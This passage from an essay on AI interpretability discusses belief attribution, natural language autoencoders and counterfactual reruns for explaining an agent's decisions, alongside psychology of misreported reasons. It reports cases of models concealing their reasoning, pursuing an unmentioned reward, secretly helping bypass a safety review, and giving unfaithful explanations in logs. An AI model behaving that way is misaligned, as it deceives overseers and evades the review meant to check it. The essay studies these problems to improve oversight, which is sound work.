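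The accuracy requirement applies only to suitable questions, so an agent can still have false beliefs, as it may in the false alarm. Accuracy is also not enough to identify a belief. A state that tracks what most people in the West believe would usually match the truth on simple facts, and would be fairly coherent too. Similarly, a state that tracks whether the bank has sent a report would nearly always match one that tracks whether intruders control the account. A tester could tell these two apart using a case in which the agent learns of a hijack only through a phone call from the supplier.

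Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside models partly because language models in 2024 did little except produce text, so observers had few choices from which to infer beliefs. Agents that move money all day provide much more behaviour to study. The fourth condition, that a state must influence the agent's choices, still matters because a state without that influence can't explain the agent's success or mistakes.

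### Translating activations into words

A probe tests only for what its designer chose to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a method that produces open-ended descriptions instead. The method trains two copies of a model together. The first receives an activation and describes it in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The first gets a larger reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. The finished systems recover about 60% to 80% of the variation among activations.

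This goal doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To keep them readable, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text and then penalise large departures from that style. They also checked the descriptions in several ways.

In one case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that instead of the calculator. A separate technique, which traces how internal features influence an output, supported this account. It would be similarly hard to tell why a payment agent acted if it read a bank's report but relied on something else.

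In another case, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description, turned the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This kind of test might expose a payment agent that, like Kant's shopkeeper, acts well only for the reward.

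Šekrst and Geld accept that this edit shows a link between the state and the choice. But they point out that the state need not be a belief about rewards, because a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, could respond to the edit in the same way.

They also object to how the method scores its descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, presents the method as a way to understand what Claude "thinks but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld reply that a description can identify an internal state without explaining what it does. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first indicates how Texas entered the model's calculation. Suppose a description of the payment agent's activations reads, "a bank's fraud report, which is why the agent will freeze the payment". The first half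 may be enough to rebuild the activations, so the second half could be false without lowering the score.

Other evidence supports the distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

The descriptions also contain invented details, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. They therefore look for themes that recur across several descriptions and check those themes by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that other checks are hardest to find where the tool would be most useful, such as when a model may have a hidden objective.

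### Explaining an incident

In October 2026 OpenAI reported misconduct by its agents for which it had no satisfying explanation. Rerunning an agent with altered inputs can help explain such cases, because this method doesn't rely on the agent's account.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of investigation. Their system looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects 30 responses to measure the effect of each edit. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B had to explain code that picks a random number. With inputs of 10 and 2, the code returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared only once in 30 responses, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors. In a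 more worrying case, a model secretly helped an employee to bypass a safety review, and the system traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". A full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether reading a model's activations makes such experiments easier to predict. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the record of another model's conversation and asked whether a certain edit would change that model's behaviour. None of three activation-reading tools, including the one that writes descriptions, improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but when the feature did affect the behaviour, they described this effect in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tools had helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, and the test excluded methods that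 alter internal states. So the result counts against relying on descriptions alone to explain an ordinary mistake.

Asking a model why it acted may offer no special advantage. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models got better at it. But a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes equally well, so there was no sign that a model had private access to its own reasons.

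People also misreport their reasons. Šekrst and Geld's summary of the psychological evidence begins with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that we often have no direct access to the processes behind our judgments. When asked why we did something, we may infer a plausible answer from the situation and our general beliefs about how people decide. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that the evidence compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, which can't show what any particular person was able to observe. Investigators have the same problem when they use an agent's general record to explain a single freeze.

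In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Their explanations differed little from those of people who had received the right photograph. Later work suggests that people base such answers partly on memory of the decision and partly on what they have since been told, and that misleading feedback has more influence when the memory is weak.

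The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished between reporting what you were attending to during a task and explaining why you reached a decision, which requires further inference. People are more reliable at the first. If a clerk freezes a payment by mistake, her manager might therefore do better to ask which documents she was looking at than why she froze it. This advice is less clearly right for a language model, which may report its input accurately because it can reread the records, whether or not it used them the first time.

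Johansson could show that people were wrong because he had recorded their original choices. A company can record far more about an agent, including the exact version of the model, everything it read and everything it wrote. Researchers can also inspect and change every number inside a language model and restart it with no memory of earlier conversations, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, but nobody can do that with a clerk.

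Suppose the payment agent's log cites the bank's report as the reason for freezing a payment, and the company runs the case again 30 times under each of three conditions. The agent freezes the payment 29 times with the original records, 28 times without the bank's report, and only twice with the report but without the earlier invoice that looks like a duplicate. The agent was almost certainly reacting to the supposed duplicate, and the explanation in its log was unfaithful. There is still a small chance that the first run was one of the rare runs in which the agent would have frozen the payment even without that invoice. If the company saved the text of that run, it can restart the model just before the decision, alter the internal state that marks the invoice as a duplicate, and see whether the agent releases the money.
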